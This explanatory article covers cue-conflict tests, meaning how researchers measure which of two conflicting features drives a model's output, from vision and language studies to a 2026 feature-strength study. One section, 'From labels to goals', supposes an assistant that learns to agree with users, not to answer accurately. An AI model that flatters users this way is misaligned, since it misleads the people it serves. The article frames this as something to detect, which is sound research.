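# What Cue-Conflict Tests Reveal About a Model's Preferences, Features and Goals

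## How cue-conflict tests work

A cue-conflict test is an experiment to find out which of two features determines a machine-learning model's output when the two conflict. A feature is any property of an input that could help predict the right answer, such as the language of a text or the shape of an object in a photograph. The experimenter trains the model on examples in which both features always point to the same answer, then tests it on examples in which they point to different ones. A model can get everything right in training and still have learned something other than what its developers intended. Cue-conflict tests try to detect such cases, which ordinary testing can miss. Researchers have run these tests on image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents.

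### The 2 × 2 design

Suppose a developer wants to train a classifier, a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, to label computer code X and ordinary prose Y. The developer gathers a few thousand passages of each. By accident, all the code comes with Spanish comments and explanations, while all the prose is in English. The classifier could therefore use either of two features to label a passage, its language or its text type. Combining these features gives four kinds of passage.

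| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | Training set: label X | Conflict set: language predicts X, text type predicts Y |
| **English** | Conflict set: language predicts Y, text type predicts X | Training set: label Y |

The *ambiguous training set* consists of Spanish code and English prose, so language and text type each predict every label. The *conflict set* consists of Spanish prose and English code, which are left out of training and for which the two features predict different labels. A classifier that sorts by language will label Spanish prose X and English code Y, while one that sorts by text type will do the reverse. The *conflict score* for a feature is the share of conflict inputs to which the model gives the label that feature predicts. If the classifier sorts 180 of 200 conflict passages by language, its conflict score is 90% for language and, since there are only two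 labels, 10% for text type.

Experimenters usually make a text classifier by *fine-tuning* a model, which means taking one that has already learned from a large body of general text (its pretraining) and training it further on a small labeled set. When researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Spanish code and English prose, it sorted the conflict passages by language, so a developer who wanted it to detect code would have ended up with a model that detected Spanish.

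A sound design also needs an *agreement set*, new test inputs on which the two features still indicate the same label. If the classifier mislabels new Spanish code and English prose, its answers on the conflict set mean little. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran 20 conflict tests on language models. They wrote the agreement sentences from templates that were not used in training, so a model that had only memorized the training templates would have failed.

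### Why perfect training accuracy is not enough

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, to reduce its errors on the training examples. The rules "X if Spanish" and "X if code" both label every passage in the ambiguous training set correctly, so reducing errors does not favor either rule. Adding ten thousand more passages of Spanish code would not change this. The usual check, testing on a sample held back from the training data, would not distinguish the rules either, because that sample comes from the same two cells.

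Let *L* be the label that language predicts and *T* the label that text type predicts, and let the classifier compute some rule *f*(*L*, *T*). To fit the training set, the rule must satisfy *f*(X, X) = X and *f*(Y, Y) = Y. The data don't constrain *f*(X, Y), the label for Spanish prose, or *f*(Y, X), the label for English code. Each can take two values, so four rules fit perfectly. One sorts by language, another by text type, a third gives X only to passages that are both Spanish and code, and the fourth gives X to any passage that is either. There are only four because we have assumed that the classifier has access only to language and text type. If it can also use other properties of the text, infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples, as Warstadt and colleagues note.

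When several rules fit the training data, the one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to generalize in one way rather than another. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) illustrate this in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* with a learner who hears that a blue triangle is a "blick". The learner might conclude that the word means "triangle" or "blue object", and only a red triangle or a blue square would show which.

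### Origins in linguistics and vision research

Linguists first encountered this problem when studying how children learn language. An English speaker turns "The birds will dive" into a question by moving "will" to the front. A child who hears only simple questions could infer either that the first auxiliary verb moves or that the auxiliary of the main clause moves. The two rules produce different questions from "The birds that can swim will dive". The first gives "Can the birds that swim will dive?" and the second gives "Will the birds that can swim dive?" Noam Chomsky held that children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules, that they all learn the main-clause rule anyway, and that humans must therefore have an innate bias toward rules about sentence structure. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and they have long disputed both its premises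 and what could explain children's preference for the main-clause rule.

Wilson (2006), in *Learning Phonology With Substantive Bias*, turned the argument into a laboratory method. Participants learned a new sound pattern, in which the "k" of "keep" changes to the "ch" of "cheap", from examples with a restricted set of vowels. Wilson then tested whether they would extend it to other vowels. They extended the change from the vowel of "cape" to the vowel of "keep", but not the other way round. Later work adopted the step of withholding the deciding evidence and then observing how the learner generalizes, and Warstadt and colleagues credit Wilson's experiment for it, although the experiment itself had no conflicting cues.

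McCoy and colleagues ran the same kind of test on neural networks, using the English question rules. Every question in the training data fit both rules, but the rules gave different answers on the test sentences. The results depended on the network's design and on the *seed*, the random number that sets a run's starting weights and the order of its training data. In one design, the share of test questions that began with the main-clause auxiliary ranged from 0.17 to 0.90 across runs that differed only in the seed, so a single run is weak evidence about a design. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) uses the method on a larger scale. It compares language models trained on Wikipedia text in four languages, with one version of each corpus stripped of the sentences that favor structural rules.

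The best-known cue-conflict test in vision research comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The researchers used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images, each with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed the images to people and to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard kind of image classifier, trained on a large photograph collection called ImageNet. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and a widely used network, ResNet-50, only 22.1%. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on photographs with randomized textures, the figure rose to 81%, so the training data account for much of the difference. The match between cues is looser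 in ImageNet than in the code example, because nobody arranged for shape and texture to agree in every photograph. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still describes these images as the de facto standard for studying such biases, but reports that many are hard for both people and networks to recognize.

### Five properties that are easy to confuse

*Preference* is a matter of which of two features decides the output when they disagree. It describes outputs and implies no desire on the model's part. If the classifier calls Spanish prose X, it prefers language to text type on that input. The strength of the preference can vary even when the label does not, and for this researchers often use *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs:

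log-odds = ln( P(X) / P(Y) )

Log-odds calculated with the natural logarithm are measured in nats. A classifier that gives X a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. The log-odds are about 2.2 nats at 90% and about 6.9 at 99.9%. Negative log-odds mean the classifier favors Y. A conflict score counts the 90% answer and the 99.9% answer as one X each.

*Reliance* is how much the output changes when someone removes or alters a feature. Suppose the developer takes a passage of Spanish code and deletes every Spanish word, leaving bare code. A classifier that prefers language may still answer X, because the code is enough when no language cue opposes it. On that passage it would combine a clear preference for language with little reliance on it. (Translating the comments into English would be another matter, since that turns the passage into a conflict input.)

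The two measures have given opposite results for the same kind of network. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, degraded one feature at a time in ordinary photographs. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its normal accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into small tiles and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that shuffling might simply remove more of the information that distinguishes one category from another. They replaced it with a smooth distortion, estimated how much category information each treatment removed, and compared treatments that removed similar amounts. All five of their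 convolutional networks then lost more accuracy from blurring than from distortion, which suggests that they rely more on texture. The estimate of lost information depends on a particular set of hand-designed image measurements, so the dispute over reliance may not be settled. Neither result overturns the finding about preference, which concerns images whose cues conflict.

*Representation* is information about a feature carried in the model's internal activations, whether or not it affects the output. Activations are the numbers a network computes between input and answer. To look for a feature in them, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the activations as input, while the model itself stays fixed. In Hermann and Lampinen (2020), *What shapes feature representations?*, the probe is a single layer trained to identify color, shape or texture from a vision network's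 activations. For the code example, the developer would train a probe to tell code from prose using passages from all four cells, because a probe trained only on Spanish code and English prose could succeed by detecting the language. The probe might do well at telling code from prose even if the classifier's answers depend only on language.

A second check is the *control task*, in which one feature alone determines the label. Here the developer would fine-tune the original model on all four cells, with X for code and Y for prose, whatever the language. If the model cannot learn this, its failure to sort by text type in the conflict test does not show what it prefers. Warstadt and colleagues ran such controls before every comparison. Models pretrained on a billion words could learn to classify sentences by grammatical features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". On conflict sentences,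 the same models mostly used surface features like capitalization. A version pretrained on about 30 billion words often favored the grammatical feature, though not on every task. The models evidently needed far less text to learn to detect a feature than to prefer it.

The other two properties help explain where preferences come from. *Predictivity* is how well a feature predicts the label in the training data. The ambiguous training set is designed so that language and text type both have 100% predictivity. If the developer replaced ten of a thousand training passages with English code labeled X, text type would stay at 100% and language would drop to 99%. *Availability* is how easily a learner can extract a feature from the input or from existing activations. Almost every word of a Spanish passage shows that it is Spanish, whereas the code may occupy a few lines.

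Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied predictivity and availability separately. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the color of each shape predicted the label 90% of the time. A network trained on these images relied more on whichever shape was larger. When the circle was sufficiently larger than the square, the network relied more on the circle even if the square was the better predictor. Availability can thus outweigh predictivity, so a preference for one feature does not show that it was the more useful one. This also makes the cat with elephant skin harder to interpret, because Burgert and colleagues point out that the texture in those images covers the background as well as the animal.

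Availability may be measurable before training starts. Hermann and Lampinen found that probes could decode color from untrained networks more easily than shape, and shape more easily than texture. The order was the same after they trained networks on images in which two of these features predicted the label equally well.

### From labels to goals

People concerned about the goals of AI systems face the same ambiguity. Suppose developers reward an assistant for accurate answers, but the users in its training conversations nearly always hold correct beliefs. Giving accurate answers and agreeing with the user then earn the same reward. Agreement is a *proxy goal*, one that leads to the same behavior as the intended goal in training but not in some new situations. The failure that results when a system pursues a proxy goal in those situations is called goal misgeneralization. When a user holds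 a mistaken belief, the two goals call for different answers, as the competing cues did in the Spanish essay, so the assistant's reply is evidence about which goal it learned. Developers can construct such a situation on purpose, before it comes up with a real user.

### The puzzle of a 50% score

A conflict score near 0% or 100% is fairly easy to interpret, but a score near 50% can have several causes. Suppose the developer tests the classifier on 100 passages of Spanish prose and 100 of English code, and it gives the label predicted by language on exactly 100 of the 200. Language and text type may influence its answers about equally. But a broken classifier that answers X to everything would get the same score, because language predicts X for all the Spanish prose and Y for all the English code. So would a classifier that gives X only to passages that are both Spanish and code, which is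 a consistent rule that uses both features and fits every training example. Random guessing would also score near 50%.

Tests with more than two labels can leave out even more information, because many of them count only the answers that match one of the two features. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one network correctly names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%, while another does so in 80% and 20%. The usual ratio gives both networks the same shape bias, even though the first correctly names either feature in only 10% of images.

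## Why an intermediate score has several explanations

A conflict score is an average over two cells of the 2 × 2 grid, and very different results in those cells can produce the same average. Call the features A and B. Let *p*₁ be the rate at which the model answers X where A predicts X and B predicts Y, and let *p*₂ be the rate at which it answers X where A predicts Y and B predicts X. If A is language and B is text type, *p*₁ is the rate of X on Spanish prose and *p*₂ is the rate of X on English code. The model follows A when it answers X in the first cell or Y in the second. With equally many inputs in each cell:

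conflict score for A = (*p*₁ + 1 − *p*₂) / 2

overall rate of X = (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / 2

The first formula equals ½ + (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/2, so the score depends only on the difference between the two rates. The score is 50% whenever the rates are equal, whether the model answers X to all of the conflict inputs, half of them or none. The overall rate of X would distinguish these cases, and together with the score it determines both *p*₁ and *p*₂. For example, a score of 70% with an overall rate of 60% can only come from *p*₁ = 80% and *p*₂ = 40%.

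### Six ways to score 50%

Random guessing and giving every passage the same label both score about 50% on a conflict set of 100 passages of Spanish prose and 100 of English code. Four other kinds of behavior can give the same score.

A classifier that uses both features can also produce an intermediate score. Suppose each feature adds 2 nats to the log-odds of the label it predicts. On Spanish code, the contributions add up to 4 nats, which gives X a 98% probability. On Spanish prose, they cancel, so the answer depends on noise, such as incidental wording. About half the answers in each conflict cell will be X.

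The developer might instead fine-tune ten copies of the model with different seeds and average their scores. If five copies always sort by language and five always sort by text type, the average is 50%, although every copy scored either 0% or 100%. A single classifier might also score 50% by following language in long passages and text type in short ones. If each cell has 50 passages of each length, the classifier follows language on 100 of the 200 passages.

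Finally, the classifier may have learned something else. If the Spanish code in the training set was longer than the English prose, "X if long" would fit the training data. With 50 long passages in each conflict cell, that rule gives X to half of each. Length is a realistic worry in the code example, which comes from *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*. The paper matched passage lengths in the test cells but not in the training cells. It did check whether length predicted which feature won, and found that length did little better than chance.

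The table shows what else the developer should expect in each case if every cell, including those in the agreement set, has equal numbers of long and short passages.

| Case | X on Spanish prose | X on English code | Agreement-set accuracy | Conflict score in repeated runs | Input subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 50% | 50% | 50% | Near 50% each time, with different answers to the same passage | No pattern |
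| One constant label | 100% or 0% | Same as Spanish prose | 50% | 50% each time, though the label may change | Same label in every subgroup |
| Even weighting with noise | 50% | 50% | About 98% | Near 50% each time | Score rises where the Spanish is more prominent and falls where the code is |
| Half the runs follow each feature | 50% on average | 50% on average | 100% | 100% or 0% | Same as the whole set within any one run |
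| Rule that switches with length | 50% | 50% | 100% | Near 50% each time if runs learn the same rule | 100% on long passages, 0% on short ones |
| Unrelated third feature (length) | 50% | 50% | 50% | Near 50% each time if runs learn the same feature | Long passages all get X, short ones all get Y |

The two conflict cells alone rule out very few explanations. Five of the six cases score 50% in both. Even a rule that always gives Y has the same results in these cells as one that gives X only to Spanish code. The two rules differ only on the agreement set, where the Spanish-code rule gets everything right.

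Repeated runs are informative because guessing produces a predictable spread of scores. When a classifier guesses on 200 passages, its score has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, so roughly 95% of runs should fall between 43% and 57%. Scores of 8% and 91% from two seeds need another explanation. A developer who reports only the mean over seeds discards this evidence, and one who trains a single copy may never notice that the results vary by seed.

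Subgroups are harder to use because the developer has to guess which property matters. The length-switching classifier would look random to someone who divided the passages by topic. A developer who tries enough divisions can also easily find a spurious pattern, so it is useful to check any pattern on a second conflict set.

### What the agreement set adds

Accuracy on the agreement set is the most direct of these checks on whether a classifier uses language or text type at all. A classifier that follows either feature, or switches between them, will label every passage in that set correctly, while one that guesses, repeats a single label or sorts by an unrelated property will get only half of them right.

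Intermediate cases can be put into numbers as well. Suppose the classifier follows language on a share *a* of inputs and text type on a share *b*, and on the remaining share *c* gives answers unrelated to either. It will be right by luck on half of that remainder:

conflict score for language = *a* + *c*/2

agreement-set accuracy = *a* + *b* + *c*/2 = 1 − *c*/2

If the conflict score is 50% and the agreement-set accuracy is 95%, the classifier ignores both features in 10% of its answers (*c*) and uses each feature in 45% (*a* and *b*). If the accuracy is 55%, *c* is 90%, and *a* and *b* are only 5% each. This calculation assumes that the classifier ignores both features equally often in the two sets. It also doesn't fit a classifier that weighs both features evenly in each answer, so *a* and *b* are best treated as rough estimates.

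High accuracy on the agreement set makes a third feature less likely but doesn't exclude it. If the developer collects new Spanish code and English prose from the same sources as before, the code will probably still be longer, and a classifier that sorts by length will do well on the agreement set. The check works only if length no longer predicts the label in the new passages. Warstadt and colleagues took a similar precaution when they wrote their agreement sentences from new templates, but nobody can remove every such correlation.

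### Averaging log-odds instead of labels

Some researchers avoid counting labels altogether. In *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, the main measure is the log-odds in favor of the label that one feature predicts, averaged over the two conflict cells. This has an advantage when a classifier leans toward one label regardless of the input. Suppose that language contributes *u* nats, text type contributes *v* nats, and the classifier adds *k* nats to X whatever the passage. The log-odds in favor of the label that language predicts are then:

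Spanish prose: *u* − *v* + *k*

English code: *u* − *v* − *k*

Averaging the log-odds in favor of language over the two cells cancels the lean toward X and leaves *u* − *v*. For example, if *u* = 6, *v* = 2.5 and *k* = 4.5, the log-odds are 8 nats in one cell and −1 in the other. The classifier therefore most often answers X in both cells, and counting the more likely label gives a conflict score of 50%, even though the average log-odds favor language by 3.5 nats.

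If contributions add up like this, the difference between the cells is twice the lean. The median difference across the study's hundreds of feature pairs was 1.3 nats, which would mean the lean was usually modest. The researchers could not use the strengths of the two features to predict which cell would show the clearer preference.

An average log-odds of zero is no easier to interpret than a conflict score of 50%. A classifier that weights the two features evenly would average zero. So would one that uses neither feature and always answers X with great confidence, since its log-odds might be 10 in one cell and −10 in the other. The study found that classifiers often collapsed to a constant label when two features were nearly tied. Publishing the log-odds for each cell would distinguish a constant label from an even weighting.

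### The linguistic bias score

Language researchers often report a different number. Warstadt and colleagues introduced the *linguistic bias score* for their tests of grammatical features against surface features. It is the Matthews correlation, a standard measure of agreement between two sets of binary labels, between the model's answers on the conflict set and the labels that the grammatical feature predicts. A model that always follows the grammatical feature scores 1, and one that always follows the surface feature scores −1. With the grammatical feature as A and cells of equal size, the formula reduces to:

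linguistic bias score = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[(*p*₁ + *p*₂)(2 − *p*₁ − *p*₂)]

When the model gives each label half the time, the denominator is 1 and the linguistic bias score is the conflict score rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so 75% becomes 0.5. When the model favors one label, the same conflict score gives a linguistic bias score further from zero. For example, rates of 60% and 40% give a conflict score of 60% and a linguistic bias score of 0.20, while rates of 20% and 0% give the same conflict score but a linguistic bias score of 0.33. A difference between models' linguistic bias scores can therefore reflect their preferences, their tendency to overuse a label, or both.

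The two measures coincide at zero, because the numerator is the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₂. Warstadt and colleagues interpret a zero as showing neither bias, which accurately describes the average but doesn't establish whether the model used the features. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* points out that a coin toss has an expected score of zero. An even weighting does too. If the model always gives the same label, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for evaluating clinical AI, warns that the correlation may be undefined when two of the four counts behind it are zero. Some software returns 0 in this case, which makes a broken classifier look balanced.

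The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters, used a reduced version of these tests. Most scores were negative, which *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) takes as evidence that models trained on so little text tend to prefer surface features. Scores near zero are harder to interpret because runs can vary widely around the same average. *Not all layers are equally as important* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2023) reports results for its winning model, ELC-BERT, over nine fine-tuning runs per test. The average was −0.01 (standard deviation 0.88) when the form of the main verb competed with the presence of the word "the", and 0.01 (standard deviation 0.15) when the presence of an adjective competed with "the".

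The zero in the first test must come largely from disagreement between runs, since a standard deviation of 0.88 is possible only if at least six of the nine runs scored above 0.5 or below -0.5. In the second test, most runs stayed near zero, so disagreement between them poorly explains the result, but most of the other cases in the table remain possible. The model may also have been less able to detect adjectives than the other two features, since it scored 0.76 on the control task for adjectives and 1.00 on the other two.

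Averaging over different tests can also produce an intermediate score. ELC-BERT's averages on six tests ranged from −0.81 to 0.44, but together they gave an overall score of −0.26, which looks like a mild preference for surface features.

### Tests with many classes

With only two labels, every answer on a conflict input matches one feature or the other. An image classifier trained on ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so it may classify a cat with elephant skin as a "teapot". The usual shape-bias score ignores such answers. If *s* is the share of images on which the answer matches the shape and *t* the share on which it matches the texture, the score is *s*/(*s* + *t*). A network that picks among the 1,000 labels at random will match the shape about 0.1% of the time and the texture about 0.1% of the time. Its shape bias will be about 50%, even though about 99.8% of its answers match neither.

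Real networks often choose neither the shape nor the texture. When convolutional networks were tested on images of the cat-and-elephant type, their top answer matched the shape 4% of the time, the texture 21% of the time, and neither 75% of the time. Kim and colleagues, who ran the test, object to the ratio because it hides how rarely a network recognizes either cue. The ratio can also rise when a network gets worse at recognizing shapes. If further training takes a network from 20% shape and 60% texture answers to 15% of each, its shape bias doubles from 25% to 50%.

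Restricting the labels makes missed cues harder to see. Evaluators commonly discard every label outside a preselected set and take the network's highest-ranked answer among those that remain. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third. If only "cat" and "dog" count, its answer becomes "cat", which is scored as following shape if the image has the shape of a cat. The effect on shape bias varies between networks. Restricting the labels raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19% to 22% but lowered InceptionV3's from 56% to 50%, so InceptionV3's apparently perfect balance was partly a product of the scoring rule.

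### Whether anyone can recognize the cues

A preference score is also hard to interpret when one cue is barely visible. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the older conflict images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. They also agreed with one another much less about textures (0.29) than about shapes (0.73), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the strong human preference for shape that Geirhos and colleagues found may therefore reflect how hard the textures are to identify.

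Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 source images in 20 categories. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. Each test image carries one cue. Shape images are white outlines on black, and texture images are rearranged patches from inside the object. In a study, 66 people were 99% accurate on shapes and 87% accurate on textures. Convolutional networks also did much better than on the older images, averaging 46% on shapes and 63% on textures.

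Their new metric uses the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking. If the correct label for image *i* has rank *r*ᵢ, the sensitivity to a cue is the mean reciprocal rank over *N* images:

sensitivity = (1/*N*) × Σ 1/*r*ᵢ

A label ranked first counts 1, one ranked second ½ and one ranked hundredth 0.01. Kim and colleagues use these values to calculate sensitivity separately for shape and texture, then define shape preference as shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. The sensitivities show whether a network with a 50% preference recognizes both cues or neither. The standard ResNet-50 scored 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, so it recognizes both fairly well and its preference is almost evenly split. A network that ranked 1,000 labels at random would also have an even split, but both its sensitivities would be below 0.01.

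The new measurements change some conclusions about training. In adversarial training, a network learns from images with small alterations designed to cause errors. On the older images, training ResNet-50 on one of the most heavily altered sets raised its shape bias from 22% to 74%. On REFINED-BIAS, the adversarially trained network was less sensitive than the standard one to both shape (0.43) and texture (0.50). Similarly, as networks' weights were stored with fewer bits, their preference for shape grew on the older test, but the new test showed that they were getting worse at recognizing both cues.

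Kim and colleagues also compared models' cue preferences with their accuracy on ordinary photographs. With the older images, the more accurate models preferred texture among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, but shape among different architectures. With REFINED-BIAS, higher accuracy went with shape preference in both comparisons. Among the ResNet-50s, higher sensitivity to either cue went with higher accuracy.

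These results support reporting the two sensitivities, but the case for the new preference score is weaker. Kim and colleagues validated it partly by checking that four kinds of training they expected to promote shape did so. All four had a significant effect on their 20 categories, but none did on categories with less distinctive cues, so the result depends heavily on the choice of categories. The images also show one cue at a time, so the cues never conflict. A network could recognize outlines and textures equally well on their own and still follow the texture whenever the two conflict.

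## Combining both features in one decision

To predict which feature a model will follow in a conflict, we need to know how it combines them. In the simplest account, each feature adds a fixed amount of evidence, measured in log-odds, for the label it predicts. Suppose Spanish adds 5 nats for label X, code adds 2 nats for X, and prose adds 2 nats against it. Spanish code then gets 7 nats in favor of X, a probability of about 99.9%, and Spanish prose gets 5 − 2 = 3 nats, or about 95%. The classifier's answer follows language on both passages, although text type also affects its confidence.

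Adding is the correct way to combine evidence if the cues are independent, meaning that among inputs with the same true label, one cue carries no information about the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, then gives:

log-odds of X given both cues = prior log-odds of X + evidence from A + evidence from B

The evidence from a cue is the logarithm of the ratio of the cue's probability if the label is X to its probability if the label is Y. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies this kind of sum to language models, with text in the prompt contributing evidence and a fixed vector added to the model's activations shifting the prior log-odds by the same amount for every input.

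### The linear case

For a simple classifier, we can work out how much each feature contributes. Let dA be the average shift in a network's activations when a passage changes from English to Spanish, and dB the average shift when it changes from prose to code. If the shifts add and *m* is the midpoint of the four cells, the average activations are:

Spanish code: *m* + ½(dA + dB)

English prose: *m* − ½(dA + dB)

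Spanish prose: *m* + ½(dA − dB)

English code: *m* − ½(dA − dB)

Now train a classifier on Spanish code and English prose that assigns each new passage to the class with the nearer average. The averages differ by dA + dB, so the classifier measures how far a passage lies in that direction from the midpoint. For a passage with activations *x*:

score = (dA + dB) · (*x* − *m*)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. A positive score means X. For average Spanish prose:

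score = (dA + dB) · ½(dA − dB) = ½(|dA|² − |dB|²)

The terms that mix dA and dB cancel. English code gets the same score with the opposite sign, so the classifier classifies by language in both conflict cells if dA is longer than dB. The lengths are squared because a longer shift both moves passages further and has more influence on the direction the classifier learns. A shift 1.5 times as long as the other therefore contributes 2.25 times as much.

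The paper with the Spanish-code example uses this derivation to explain how its probes behaved. The derivation is exact for the nearest-average classifier and approximate for the probes, which were trained with a strong penalty on large weights. It assumes that activations vary equally in all directions. If they don't, the same result holds once distances are measured relative to the variation.

### A high score with a useful loser

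Suppose dA has length 3, dB has length 2, and the two are at right angles. Individual passages scatter around their cell's average with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The vector dA + dB has length √13, or about 3.61, so scores within a cell have a standard deviation of about 1.80. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, the classifier should behave as follows:

| Test input | Average score | Share that get X |
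|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | 6.5 | More than 99.9% |
| Spanish, with text type neutral | 4.5 | 99% |
| Spanish prose | 2.5 | 92% |
| Code, with language neutral | 2.0 | 87% |

The classifier uses text type as well as language, even though its conflict score for language is 92%. When language is neutral, meaning that the activations lie halfway between those for its two values, code alone is enough for the right label 87% of the time. A classifier that ignored text type would have scored 99.9% on the same conflict set.

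The 92% also doesn't show how similar the two features' contributions were. Shifts of length 3 and 2.9 produce the same score if the noise is 0.05 instead of 0.5. Text type then affects the decision almost as much as language, and code alone practically always gets X. With the original noise of 0.5, those shifts would score 56%. Combining both features therefore gives an intermediate score only when the difference between their contributions is small relative to the noise. A classifier with little noise can use both features heavily and still score near 0% or 100%, so an extreme score doesn't show that it ignores the feature that loses the conflict.

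### Predicting 1,326 contests

The Spanish-code experiment was one of 1,326 contests in a 2026 study of *feature strength*, a number meant to predict how each feature will fare against any other. The researchers chose 37 features of text with two values each, including hedging, passive voice, medical subject matter, capital letters and the presence of a particular emoji. These make 666 pairs, and the researchers could fill all four cells of the grid for 663 of them. They trained a model on each of those 663 pairs in both directions, for example once on Spanish code and English prose and once on English code and Spanish prose.

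The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the intended values of both features. Simple programs added the mechanical features, such as capital letters. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics, so the topic could not reveal the label. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to answer X or Y. They also trained probes on the original model's activations with the same ambiguous training sets, so the probes, like the fine-tuned models, could use either feature to predict the label.

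From the results, the researchers estimated 37 strengths, one per feature, to fit each contest's average log-odds over the two conflict cells:

average log-odds in favor of A ≈ strength of A − strength of B

The researchers compare these strengths to Elo ratings, which predict the result of a chess game from the difference between two players' ratings. Adding 10 to every strength would change nothing, because only the differences matter. To test the formula, they left out one pair at a time, estimated the strengths from the remaining pairs and predicted the missing result. The strengths predicted the winner in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for probes. They also predicted the margin fairly well, with a fit of 0.74 for fine-tuning and 0.85 for probes, where 1 is perfect.

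The contests were also almost perfectly *transitive*. When feature A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C 98.4% of the time in fine-tuned models and 99.7% in probes. If coin tosses decided each contest, 75% of triples would be transitive.

A classifier that always used the stronger feature and ignored the other would also produce perfectly transitive results, so knowing which feature wins each test doesn't establish that classifiers combine features. The margins are better evidence. If the classifier ignored the losing feature, its confidence should depend only on the winning one, whereas the formula predicts a smaller margin when the losing feature is stronger. This evidence is still indirect, because a strong competing feature might make the classifier learn the winning feature less well during training without affecting individual answers afterwards.

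Language and "leetspeak" (replacing letters with digits, as in "l33t") were among the strongest features, and both run through an entire passage. Safety-relevant features such as lying were among the weakest. On a sample of 100 pairs, the ranking in fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.92 with the rankings in four other models, including ones from different developers. The ranking did not carry over straightforwardly when six features competed at once.

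The researchers designed the experiments, but an AI system carried out most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers rate the study's rigor slightly below that of a mid-program update from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. They give the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct but think at least one conclusion is probably wrong. Their main worry is how the AI system generated the passages, which they only spot-checked. A systematic flaw in the passages could make a feature look strong in all of its contests, so the consistency of the ranking does not remove this concern.

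### When one number per feature is not enough

If each feature had a fixed strength, making its signal more extreme should help it by a similar amount against any other feature. The researchers tested this with the 33 features that vary by degree. In one test of emotional tone against lying, they replaced ordinary false statements with passages whose every sentence was absurd. One passage attributed the tides to clockwork engines installed under the Atlantic in 1812. The fine-tuned model still labeled it by its flat tone, with a margin of 5.6 nats.

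Intensifying the losing feature moved the fine-tuned models 3.7 nats toward it on average. The gain depended on the competing feature, at 2.2 nats when the two were widely separated and 6.7 when they were nearly tied. Intensifying the losing feature reversed 58% of the near ties but not the decisive contests, which had margins of 10 to 30 nats. Some of the reversals may be due to chance, since retraining on unchanged data also sometimes changed the winner. The probes moved by only 0.22 nats on average, and the winner changed in one of their 663 contests.

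Reversing the correlation in the training data caused more trouble for the additive account. Suppose the developer trains on English code and Spanish prose instead. The class averages now differ by dA − dB, and Spanish code is a conflict input. Its average score in favor of language's label is:

(dA − dB) · ½(dA + dB) = ½(|dA|² − |dB|²)

This margin is the same as before, so the same feature should win. If the shifts are not at right angles, the noise can change, which would alter the conflict score but not which feature wins on average.

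Several fine-tuned models broke this rule. When the training set paired confident, happy passages against hedged, sad ones, the model learned to sort by mood. When it paired confident, sad passages against hedged, happy ones, the model sorted by confidence. The feature the model sorted by also changed with the pairing for argumentative structure and a planted string of characters, and for sycophancy and the use of parentheses. These reversals almost never happened with probes, as we would expect from the derivation. They were more common when the two features shifted the activations in related directions, but many related pairs did not reverse, and the researchers could not explain the difference. A developer who tests only one of the two pairings may therefore mistake the effect of a particular combination for a general preference for one feature.

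The researchers also tried to get the model to use the weaker feature by adding a third cell to the training data. Suppose language is the stronger feature but the developer wants a code detector, and so adds Spanish prose with the label Y. Two of the four possible rules still fit the data. One sorts by text type, and the other gives X only to passages that are both Spanish and code. They differ only on English code, the cell left out of training, which is X under the first rule and Y under the second.

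An additive classifier can fit all three cells without learning to sort by text type. Let *u* and *v* again be the nats from language and text type, and *k* the constant lean toward X. Then:

Spanish prose gets Y only if *u* − *v* + *k* < 0

English code gets X only if −*u* + *v* + *k* > 0

Both can be true only if *v* is greater than *u*, so training has to make text type contribute more than language to produce a code detector. If language still contributes more, a bias toward Y can make the classifier label Spanish prose correctly, but it will then mislabel English code. In that case, the classifier has learned the rule that requires both features.

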